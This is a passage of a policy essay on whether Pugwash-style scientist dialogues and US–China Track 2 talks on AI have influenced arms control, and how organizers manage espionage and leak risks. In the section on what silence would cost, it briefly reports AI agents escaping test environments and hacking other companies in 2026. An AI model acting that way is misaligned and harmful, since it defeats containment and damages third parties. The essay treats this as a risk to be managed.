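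The fear of false reassurance has a better basis. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT who advised President Eisenhower and then became President Kennedy's science adviser, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow. He told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union broke a testing moratorium that had lasted almost three years. Conservative senators later said that Soviet scientists had been "lying" to Wiesner while their country planned the tests. The scientists may have lied, sincerely described a policy that Khrushchev then changed, or known nothing about the plans. Wiesner could not have known in Moscow which was true, and the senators offered no way to tell afterwards.

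### How Western governments handled it

The State Department sent no official representative to the Pugwash conferences, so that it could disown an unwelcome result, but it "discreetly" briefed American participants. British diplomats learned this in 1965. In 1963 the Foreign Office had asked Washington who the American delegates to the Dubrovnik conference were and whether they planned to introduce official views. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought Pugwash was most useful for getting reactions to ideas that the State Department was considering but had not adopted.

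Governments could also keep scientists from attending meetings. The French scientist Michel Magat missed a radiation conference in Vermont in 1958 because his American visa came too late. He suspected that his "pacifist activities" were the reason, and warned Pugwash against meeting in the United States. NATO travel restrictions kept East German scientists out of the 1962 conference in London. They began corresponding with West German colleagues as a result, which later contributed to a Pugwash study group on European security.

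### Too red for Congress, too American for others

Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's investigation, wanted to discredit the meetings. The subcommittee's 139-page study, *Pugwash conferences* (1961), portrayed communist scientists as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" who had outmatched their Western colleagues in most contacts so far. The directives show that the study was right about party discipline, although Dodd could not have seen them. Rubinson says that Dodd's sources were favourable articles in left-wing publications such as *The Daily Worker*, which proved that communists liked Pugwash but not that they controlled it.

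Eaton made the accusation easy to believe. He argued that trade between the two countries mattered more than ideology, and he hosted Khrushchev in 1959. The Soviet Union awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize the next year. The American group's leaders publicly distanced themselves from him and decided in the early 1960s to stop taking his money. In 1963 they approached about thirty foundations. Fifteen were "flops", according to the physicist Bernard Feld, who led the fundraising, and seven of nine pending applications later failed too. In 1967 the group went back to Eaton and asked for $10,000.

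Other sources of money also raised suspicions. The Soviet Academy helped pay for the London office, partly with a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not spend. In 1960 the Ford Foundation suggested that the American group replace its leaders with more "reliable" people. The group kept its leaders, and the foundation still paid for the next conference. In 1967 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly funded a wide range of private organizations. Feld checked and reported that the CIA's front foundations had all turned Pugwash down.

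By then some people on the left thought that Pugwash was too hostile to communism. Eaton complained in 1966 that "aggressively anti-communist" scientists, some with CIA links, were gaining influence in it. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the CIA in 1961. Rubinson finds that Feld and his colleagues worried more about looking like American puppets than Soviet ones. That worry was probably justified where their European colleagues were concerned, since they might have left a group that the CIA ran. But Feld and his colleagues lost support in Washington because they were accused of being Soviet puppets.

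### President Johnson declines to send greetings

Kennedy had sent greetings to the Pugwash conferences, and Lyndon Johnson sent them once, in early 1964. When Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty asked for another message that September, for the conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of a repeated blessing. A State Department official had privately given Bundy a different reason, which was that a message might hurt the president in an election year because of criticism in Congress.

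Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear, since the Congressional Record for 1963 and 1964 contains no remarks about Pugwash. But Dodd's Senate Internal Security Subcommittee was still following the movement. Its *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) reviews Pugwash as of October 1964, a month after the request and a month before the election. Johnson also said privately that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism.

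At the Karlovy Vary conference, according to a press release, one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that access to influential Eastern European scientists was worth a small propaganda advantage for Moscow. Both men had a point, but Thompson's mattered more for the American scientists' influence at home. After another critical statement in Venice in 1965, Thompson warned that the government would probably not view future meetings favorably.

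Bundy objected to only some scientific contact with the Soviet bloc. In December 1966 he helped announce a plan for an East–West research centre, which led to an institute near Vienna that still exists. The US government could shape that project, but it could not stop American scientists from criticizing the Vietnam War at a Pugwash conference.

### Did the talks help to limit nuclear weapons?

Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed a test ban, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed one. Historians have often given Pugwash some of the credit. The most direct evidence concerns Wiesner, who told Eisenhower and his science advisers after Lac Beauport that a ban would not endanger American security. In 1987 he wrote that his Soviet contacts from Pugwash had been "very important" to his work on the ban under Kennedy.

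This shows that the meetings informed someone with access to the president, but not that the treaty depended on them. Wiesner was judging his own influence, 24 years later. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser in 1960, told a Pugwash organizer that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". The governments had been negotiating since 1958 and reached agreement only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both of them.

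The content of the treaty gives another reason for caution. In London in 1962, American and Soviet participants jointly proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and underground explosions. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet territory, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year as well. Their officials had misunderstood each other about the number. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had accepted two to four, while Kennedy said the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal, so it did not include the proposed stations.

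The argument that these meetings influenced missile defence policy is based on a change in the Soviet position. In January 1964, at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Most Soviet listeners found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for such systems when he met President Johnson in 1967. But by 1971 Soviet negotiators wanted to limit missile defences first, and the two countries signed a treaty limiting them in 1972.

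American and Soviet scientists had discussed the argument repeatedly in between, at Pugwash and in a smaller bilateral group that grew out of it. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig called them "icebreakers". But Moscow had other reasons to change its mind. Its own system worked poorly, a better one would have been very expensive, and the United States was developing defences that might have outclassed it. The scientists probably helped Soviet officials understand the American argument, but it is harder to show that the officials would have rejected a treaty without them.

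Kraft and Sachse list many tributes to Pugwash, from Mikhail Gorbachev's praise to the Nobel Peace Prize it shared in 1995, but they treat its effects as a question for research. Evangelista, who has done more than most to document Soviet scientists' influence, remarks in the same book that many of its chapters are "curiously devoid" of discussion of the impact on war and peace. The physicist Richard Garwin, a veteran of the conferences, decided in 1967 that they had "accomplished almost nothing", but added that they had educated people, some of them very important. Educating such people would be a real benefit, but historians can seldom trace it to a particular decision.

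### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The results of a later project are easier to observe. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American side, and his main Soviet partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev. In July, American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site.

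The stations mattered partly because of the rock. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield *Y*, from the magnitude *m* of the waves it produces:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the local geology. The old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock of Nevada, so *a* is about 0.4 higher there. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 500 kilotons. Instruments near the test site could help measure the difference.

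The project also showed that the Soviet government would let Americans operate monitoring equipment in the country, which it had refused for most of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was not testing when the stations opened, and after it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during its tests. The Reagan administration, which opposed a complete test ban, disliked the arrangement. Private Americans had made an agreement with a Soviet state body on a subject the two governments disagreed about, which the Logan Act seems to forbid, but nobody prosecuted them.

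In 1988 the governments measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. The order of events suggests that the private stations made the official experiment easier to accept. But Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy on inspections, and also agreed to them for military exercises and medium-range missiles. Without Cochran, there would probably have been no American seismometers at Karkaralinsk in 1986, but the governments might still have held a joint experiment two years later.

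### Sharing the lock but not the bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States also shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These locks stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. Sharing them benefited the United States because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

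Knowing how a weapon's lock works doesn't give a rival the code or help it build a bigger bomb. The example applies only partly to private dialogues, because the American government decided what to disclose. A weapons engineer who made that decision alone at a conference might have disclosed too much, or been imprisoned even if the disclosure was appropriate.

### Where the comparison stops

Both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs when their scientists first met in Nova Scotia, so neither needed to learn from the other how to build one. Their governments also controlled the weapons and had long-established rules about which facts were secret. Today, however, the most advanced AI systems belong to companies. A company decides what its employees may say, its secrets can change with each new model, and the government may not know which of those secrets matter to national security. Officials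 briefing a delegation bound for Beijing may therefore know less about the sensitive parts of the subject than the delegates do.

Safety research is also harder to separate from capabilities research in AI than it was from weapons research in the nuclear case. A seismometer detects an explosion without helping anyone build a better bomb, but some AI safety methods, such as training with human feedback, also make models much more capable. A nuclear test shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away, while training an AI model produces no comparable signal that a foreign scientist could record from a distance.

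Pugwash is also a poor guide to China because Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and did not return until 1985. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan still kept in touch with foreign colleagues. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. When an MIT professor proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists in 1966, Feld liked the idea but expected the American government to oppose it.

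Another difference is that Wiesner could go home from a conference and speak to a president who had the power to stop American nuclear tests. A safety researcher might return from a meeting with Chinese colleagues convinced that a certain kind of training is too dangerous, but she would first have to persuade her employer. Even if she succeeded, the company's American competitors could continue that training.

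## What has contact on AI achieved so far?

AI dialogues have produced papers and joint statements, and have introduced people who would probably never have met otherwise. Supporters also credit them with helping to bring about the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the statement on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made that November. Neither government has released its records, so the evidence comes from participants' memories, published texts and the order of events.

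### The Geneva talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva talks. They don't write as participants, which makes their support stronger evidence, but they name no official who used the dialogue's work and no idea that passed from the dialogue to Geneva. They also say the talks focused on military uses of AI, whereas the Carnegie Endowment says the American team came to discuss the most extreme risks from AI and the Chinese team wanted export controls lifted.

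The claim is still plausible. The dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, and its members included former officials from both countries. But it wasn't the only dialogue. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. At their summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, and their own staffs must have done some of the preparation.

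The Geneva meeting went badly. Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House and takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called it "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of what they were meant to discuss. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese member of the same dialogue, wrote in a reply to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* that he also saw no substantive outcomes. The dialogue's members had been comparing their countries' worries about AI since 2019, so they were well placed to warn of such a mismatch. Perhaps they did, and the officials ignored them. Either way, the official teams do not seem to have built much on the dialogue's work.

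Official talks then stalled for two years while exchanges among experts and companies stayed fairly active, according to a participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* If unofficial contact was steady throughout, it cannot explain why the governments started talking again in 2026 rather than 2025. The new developments that spring were Anthropic's Mythos model and a presidential summit in Beijing. Years of unofficial contact may still have made the restart easier.

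### The nuclear statement

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in White House wording quoted by Dawn. An official Chinese summary contained similar language. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement an important first step.

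Jack Shanahan, a retired general who has spent years in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR in a report carried by KPBS that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He knows what participants discussed, but he left government well before 2024, so he didn't see how the White House or the Chinese leadership made the decision.

Official diplomacy is another possible explanation for the Lima statement. The United States had already committed to human control, and the Biden administration wanted China to do the same. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts an earlier attempt that ended without any formal discussions on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI powered nukes*, describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear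 arms talks of any kind. A month before Lima, the administration issued a memorandum that barred the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Since the statement required little of Beijing, patient pressure from Sullivan could have produced it without help from scholars.

The two explanations are compatible. Chinese scholars who had discussed the subject for years could have told their foreign ministry that the promise was harmless, which would have made Sullivan's job easier. But Zheng, who had good reason to credit his own dialogue for the Lima agreement, doesn't do so and calls the agreement "largely symbolic". Sarah Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence of an effect, because she was the official who put ideas into Track 2 and took them out again, whereas no one in a similar position has so far supported Shanahan's claim.

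The understanding that Scott Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is broader, since it covers all major military operations. Xi spoke more generally, saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major.

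### One paper, four opinions

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's 2026 paper on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors is easier to assess because anyone can read it. It is a set of individual contributions rather than an agreed text. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote the main essay, building on remarks by another participant, Colin Kahl. Another American, Michael O'Hanlon, and two Chinese members, Qi Haotian and Zheng, each wrote a signed response.

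Chan makes three proposals. The United States and China could agree on common safety guidelines, so that a criminal refused by an American model cannot simply switch to a more permissive Chinese one. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including the prompts they used. They could also set up emergency lines for cases such as a third party attacking one country and making the other look responsible.

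All three respondents share his concern about misuse, but they differ on how to respond. O'Hanlon doubts that governments can control AI as they control nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for. Qi wants to start small, with matching safeguards on answers to chemical and biological questions and joint exercises in Track 2 meetings. He also opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which he thinks would hurt developing countries. Zheng thinks cooperation between the two countries is not enough and wants to bring in the United Nations. He says the two countries should aim to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, not to constrain each other's AI development.

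MacCarthy and Schonander call this "a common understanding", which is too strong a term for four essays. They also endorse Chan's recommendations for the 2026 summit, so other commentators took up the paper, but it is harder to tell whether governments did. Bessent said official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, which hosts Track 2 talks, that he also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

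Those plans resemble two of Chan's three proposals, but that is weak evidence that the proposals influenced them. Washington and Moscow set up a nuclear hotline in 1963, so an AI hotline is an obvious idea. Misuse by non-state actors is an obvious starting point too, since neither government wants to help terrorists. When Kimmel polled former negotiators and Track 2 participants, it ranked among the top topics for combined feasibility and value. Officials who had just read about what Mythos could do to a bank's software also had their own reason to worry about who might get hold of it.

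### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have been more ambitious. In October 2023, scientists meeting in Britain called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including no copying or improving themselves without human approval, no helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and no deceiving their developers. That September in Venice, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants again called for red lines, this time verifiable by outsiders.

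No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. The red lines more plausibly had an influence. Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, so the companies already had examples to copy. The scientists may have made the idea more respectable in China, though that would be hard to show without testimony from Zhipu.

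In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues followed up on the Venice meeting's interest in verification. But two of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, so their work shows the organizers pursuing their own agenda rather than someone else adopting it.

Before October 2023, an American could reasonably have wondered whether any leading Chinese computer scientist was worried about losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has since put his name to that concern in public. His signature shows that at least one is worried, though it doesn't show what the Chinese government will do.

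### What governments learn

Some former officials defend talks by arguing that Washington can learn from them even without an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this case in July 2026. She said talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", including what has worked there and what has failed. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

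Chu was defending official talks, but her argument applies at least as well to unofficial ones, where people speak more freely. It also describes the unintended disclosure that both governments fear, as seen by the government that receives the information. A Chinese official who read her remarks in a Hong Kong newspaper would have a strong reason to keep his engineers at home, though a colleague at the MSS could use the same argument for sending them, since they would come back with information about American laboratories.

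Two rivals cannot both benefit from sharing a secret that one can use against the other, such as a Chinese developer's shortage of chips, but other information can help both. For example, if an American learns that a Chinese developer never tests whether its models will help with biological weapons, and persuades it to start, both countries are safer and the developer has given up little.

Participants mostly report learning things of this milder kind. David Edelman, another former White House official in the Brookings dialogue, thought it important to hear Chinese counterparts say that AI was moving faster than their own government could keep up with. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared dialogues to a road map of each side's views and likely reactions. The writer at Geopolitechs was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety", which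 is useful to know before drafting an agreement that uses the term.

None of these people gives an example of a decision improved by something learned at a dialogue. There may be no office that could make good use of the information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a structure that combines skill in testing models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. A participant might learn something important about how Chinese laboratories test their models, then find that the diplomats cannot judge it and the engineers have no say in policy. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments from laboratories, universities and safety organizations before official AI talks, as it did for the new US–China Board of Trade.

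### The sceptics' record

In Kimmel's poll, people who had negotiated with China expected less from talks than people who attend Track 2 dialogues. The negotiators' experience deserves weight, but they were rating future official talks, so the poll doesn't measure what unofficial ones have achieved. The dialogue participants may be more optimistic because they have had recent conversations with Chinese experts that the negotiators have not, or because they spend too much time with people who already favour cooperation.

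Sceptics can also point to the cyber agreement of September 2015. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by hacking to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, because neither country would accept the other as a judge of its intentions. By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking it.

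The agreement seemed to work for a while. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but it found that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces. The agreement may have prolonged a decline that had other causes. A promise that humans will take part in every major military operation would be at least as hard to check, since an outsider would have to know whether a human or an AI gave the order.

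China has also broken off dialogues during political crises. It cut back contact after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it suspended climate and law enforcement talks as well as military ones. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

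Suspended talks sometimes resume. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks at their November 2023 summit, and in November 2026 one working group met in Washington on crisis communication and another in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Talks that resume only after a crisis can't help during it, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the Pelosi visit and the balloon. Edelman attributes its survival to mutual interest, not mutual trust. It may also have survived because Beijing has less reason to suspend a seminar than a channel that Washington values.

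Another complaint is that Beijing demands concessions just for taking part in talks. In November 2023 the United States lifted trade restrictions imposed on a Chinese police forensics institute over abuses in Xinjiang, as China agreed to resume cooperation against drug trafficking. Critics could fairly call that a concession made just to get China talking, although China did later tighten controls on some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In AI, the equivalent would be "chips for safety", the Carnegie Endowment's term for a deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

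Washington has not announced such a deal. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The complaint is also weaker against Track 2, because unofficial American participants cannot lift export controls. They can offer Beijing only lesser things, such as prestige, an attentive audience and sympathetic articles.

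### What silence would cost

In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. If the next victim were a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the hack was an American attack or an American accident. Someone in Washington could call to say it was an accident, though the call might go unanswered. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe the caller if their own scientists had already explained to them how agents escape and what the traces look like, since they could not learn this during the call.

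Unofficial contact can also preserve working relationships when official ones fail. In 2011 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build a centre in Beijing to train guards and technicians to protect nuclear material, and it opened in 2016. *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says such a project would be exceedingly difficult for the two governments now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has co-organized a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security since 2018. In July 2026 the participants met at the centre and agreed that humans must stay involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions.

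This is an organizer's account of its own meeting, but the agreement could be put into practice unusually directly. The Chinese state agency that runs the centre co-organized the meeting and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific. If it added the principle to its courses, outsiders could see the change. The participants also hope to influence a 2027 conference on the treaty that protects nuclear material, where outsiders could again check whether the agreement had any effect.

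The lack of contact on AI has done no visible harm so far. No known AI accident between the two countries during the gap after Geneva would have ended better if they had been talking. But contact of this sort is a precaution, like insurance, and two years without such an accident are little evidence of whether it is needed, especially since autonomous agents were much less capable for most of that period.

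### How to measure an effect

To say what a dialogue achieved, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Lima statement had a 40% chance of happening given years of Track 2 talks and a 30% chance without them. In 100 histories with the talks, 40 would include the statement. In 100 without them, 30 would. If the talks never prevented a statement, 10 of the 40 happened because of them, so the chance that the statement depended on Track 2 is

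(0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25%

Shanahan's "only possible" would be accurate if the 30% chance of an agreement without the unofficial talks were really zero. Sullivan's separate conversations with Wang make that hard to believe. But even a modest effect, such as raising the odds of a nuclear agreement by ten percentage points, would be well worth the cost of flights and hotel rooms.

Researchers could replace these invented numbers with better ones by tracing particular ideas. They would find when a proposal first appeared in a dialogue, look for it in government papers, and ask officials who never attended where they had heard it. They would also have to count the failures. Shanahan's group was drafting a code of conduct for autonomous weapons by 2020, but the two governments have not announced one. Counting the Lima statement but not this code would make dialogues look more effective than they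 are.

In principle, an organizer could test a dialogue's effect by listing ten proposals of similar difficulty, choosing five at random for discussion, and checking two years later which of the ten had reached official talks. If three of the discussed proposals and one of the others had, the dialogue would seem to have tripled a proposal's chances, but luck alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 26% of the time. Several dialogues would therefore have to pool their results, and participants would have to avoid discussing the other proposals, even informally.

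The informational benefit is easier to test. Before a meeting, officials could write down their estimate of the probability that, for example, China will share test results for a new model within a year. They could revise the estimate after hearing from participants, and later compare both numbers with what happened. One round would prove little. Hass says progress in his own dialogue has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by a sudden improvement, so the officials would have to repeat the exercise for years.

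## What do organizers do to limit the risks?

A dialogue that takes years to show results has to avoid leaks and scandals in the meantime. Organizers can influence this through how they handle money, guests, subjects, places and publicity. The fullest advice for AI dialogues comes from Guest and colleagues, who borrow much of it from *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a 2015 handbook by Peter Jones. Jones wrote mainly about settling violent conflicts, and Guest and colleagues say they have limited experience with AI safety dialogues. Organizers' pages and interviews show that they use some of the recommended measures, but nobody seems to have tested how well any of them works.

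### Who pays and who hosts

Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations that have no strong ties to a political party and no reputation for being soft or hard on a participating country. They want AI dialogues to avoid the damage that Cyrus Eaton's money did to Pugwash. Fewer funders meet these criteria. Naming the funder publicly also makes it harder for a state to hide its role.

One long-running nuclear dialogue instead relied on government money. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, reports that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on 22 Track 1.5 meetings in Beijing and Hawaii between 2004 and 2019, or roughly $230,000 per meeting. The money came with senior participants and attentive officials, but it also let the agency end the talks. It did so in early 2020, partly because China refused to begin official talks and the rank of the Chinese participants was falling.

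The Pentagon also wanted information from these meetings. Wheeler (2014) assessed them in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, as part of a study of China's nuclear weapons that Congress had ordered, and concluded that Americans learned a modest amount from them, slowly. Chinese participants who suspected their American hosts of collecting information were therefore right, although the Americans did it fairly openly. By Wheeler's account, the Chinese protected themselves by avoiding questions and by seldom sending their best-informed strategists.

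An organizer's own aims can also raise suspicion. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to explain at the start why they took on the job, because participants lose trust if they later discover an unexpected motive. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, openly aims to reduce extreme risks from AI. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum began in 2023 as a project of the non-profit FAR.AI and has since become independent.

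The Chinese partner that organizers choose largely determines who will come from China. Asia Society (2024) openly names the Communist Party's International Department as its partner in a Track 1.5 dialogue. The United States Institute of Peace has met delegations led by CICIR, the think tank that Western researchers link to the MSS. Participants who know about such ties can take them into account. Cutting off every partner with ties to the state would leave few Chinese institutions to talk to, and none with much influence.

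Choosing a reputable partner does not remove the risk, however. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Strategic Security Dialogue* records a session in Shanghai on 21 March 2017 that the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences co-hosted and in which former US defence secretary William Perry took part. About three months later, the FBI described the academy's links to the MSS in a court statement. Nothing suggests that anybody approached a participant at the session. The FBI already believed in March that the academy had these links, and it might have told an organizer who asked, or it might have kept this secret.

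### Choosing and checking participants

Jones's handbook, as Guest and colleagues summarize it, favours people who follow rules, have good connections and can look beyond official positions. Good connections would also make a participant attractive to an intelligence service. For AI dialogues, Guest and colleagues add that organizers could select people who will respect a ban on sharing technical specifics, and perhaps leave out researchers who build the most advanced systems. Excluding those researchers would reduce the risk of leaks, because the remaining participants would know fewer company secrets.

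Leaving engineers out of a meeting reduces the risk of leaks, but the resulting proposals may not work. An essay on the website China-US Focus complains that foreign policy and military specialists already dominate AI dialogues and few people from industry attend. Participants in the National Committee's digital economy dialogue likewise asked for more AI companies to take part. Organizers can at least exchange lists of participants' backgrounds beforehand, to avoid a mismatch like the one at the Geneva talks.

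Legal review starts with checking who will be invited. Bucknall and colleagues describe the checks that researchers usually make before working with partners in a rival country. They consider whether anyone could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links. They also check names and institutions against sanctions lists, and the subject against the US list of export-controlled items. Few of these tools deal specifically with AI. A lawyer who used them to screen participants in a dialogue would find out if someone's employer was under export restrictions, but not if a genuine professor reported to an intelligence service. None of the organizers named here seems to have published its screening procedure, so it is hard to know how thorough the screening is.

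Some dialogues invite people from third countries. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, summarizes almost two years of Track 2 work by American, Chinese and international delegations. The international delegation included people from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere. The subjects closely match those of the 2024 meeting in Thailand, which was probably part of the same series. A Swiss or Indian participant makes it harder to treat every point as a gain for Washington or Beijing, and makes the meeting look less like a private negotiation.

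Including more countries gives the organizer more people to check, under more countries' laws. It is also hard to balance the group. Guest and colleagues note that among the ten countries producing the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. A Chinese participant surrounded by Americans, Britons and Canadians may not feel that the extra countries have eased the rivalry. Inviting Russians would help with that, but American lawyers would have to consider another set of sanctions.

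### The same faces

The National Committee keeps inviting the same core group to its security dialogue so that they come to trust each other. Brookings (2025) likewise described "consistent teams" from both countries in its own dialogue. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who writes in Roberts's volume, partly credits the success of the Pentagon-funded talks to the fact that almost the same group met twice a year. Participants who know each other are also better at noticing when somebody departs from the usual official line, which helps limit the risk of mixed signals.

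Regular participants become known targets. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, for example, lists Andrew Yao as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Such a listing adds little risk for a famous scientist, whom any intelligence service could find anyway, but it adds more for a little-known policy researcher with access to a government or an AI company.

**Illustration (invented probability).** Suppose each meeting brings a 2% chance that an intelligence service approaches a given participant. Somebody who attended all 22 of the Pentagon-funded meetings would have this chance of at least one approach:

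1 − 0.98²² ≈ 36%

Sending a different person each time would spread the risk of an approach over 22 people, none of whom would be worth years of attention. The expected number of approaches would stay the same, at 22 × 0.02 = 0.44, and newcomers would be worse at recognizing an odd request. Wheeler adds that regulars face the practical difficulty of keeping up friendships with foreign colleagues while obeying counterintelligence and export rules.

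### An agenda that people can discuss safely

Careful choice of agenda is probably the most useful safeguard against technical disclosure, because some subjects are more likely than others to reveal secrets. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents. An organizer who starts from published texts knows that participants can say something useful without revealing secrets. But published texts lag behind the technology and may omit the newest dangers.

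The format of a meeting also affects the risks. At the first Pentagon-funded meetings, participants presented formal written papers and then answered questions. Participants can show a paper to their employer before they leave home, but they can't do the same with their answers. These meetings were rather stiff, and in later years the organizers added small groups and simulated crises. Participants at a meeting in Thailand called the countries in one simulation Green-Land and Blue-Land, according to DefenseScoop. A retired general can discuss what Green-Land would do after an accident without describing his own country's plans, although a careful listener may still draw conclusions.

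Shared vocabulary reduces mixed signals. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, after finding that they lacked common definitions. Shared definitions are still needed. In 2025, participants in the National Committee's digital economy dialogue pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two people can agree on a sentence and mean different things. A glossary takes months of work and can't settle policy disagreements.

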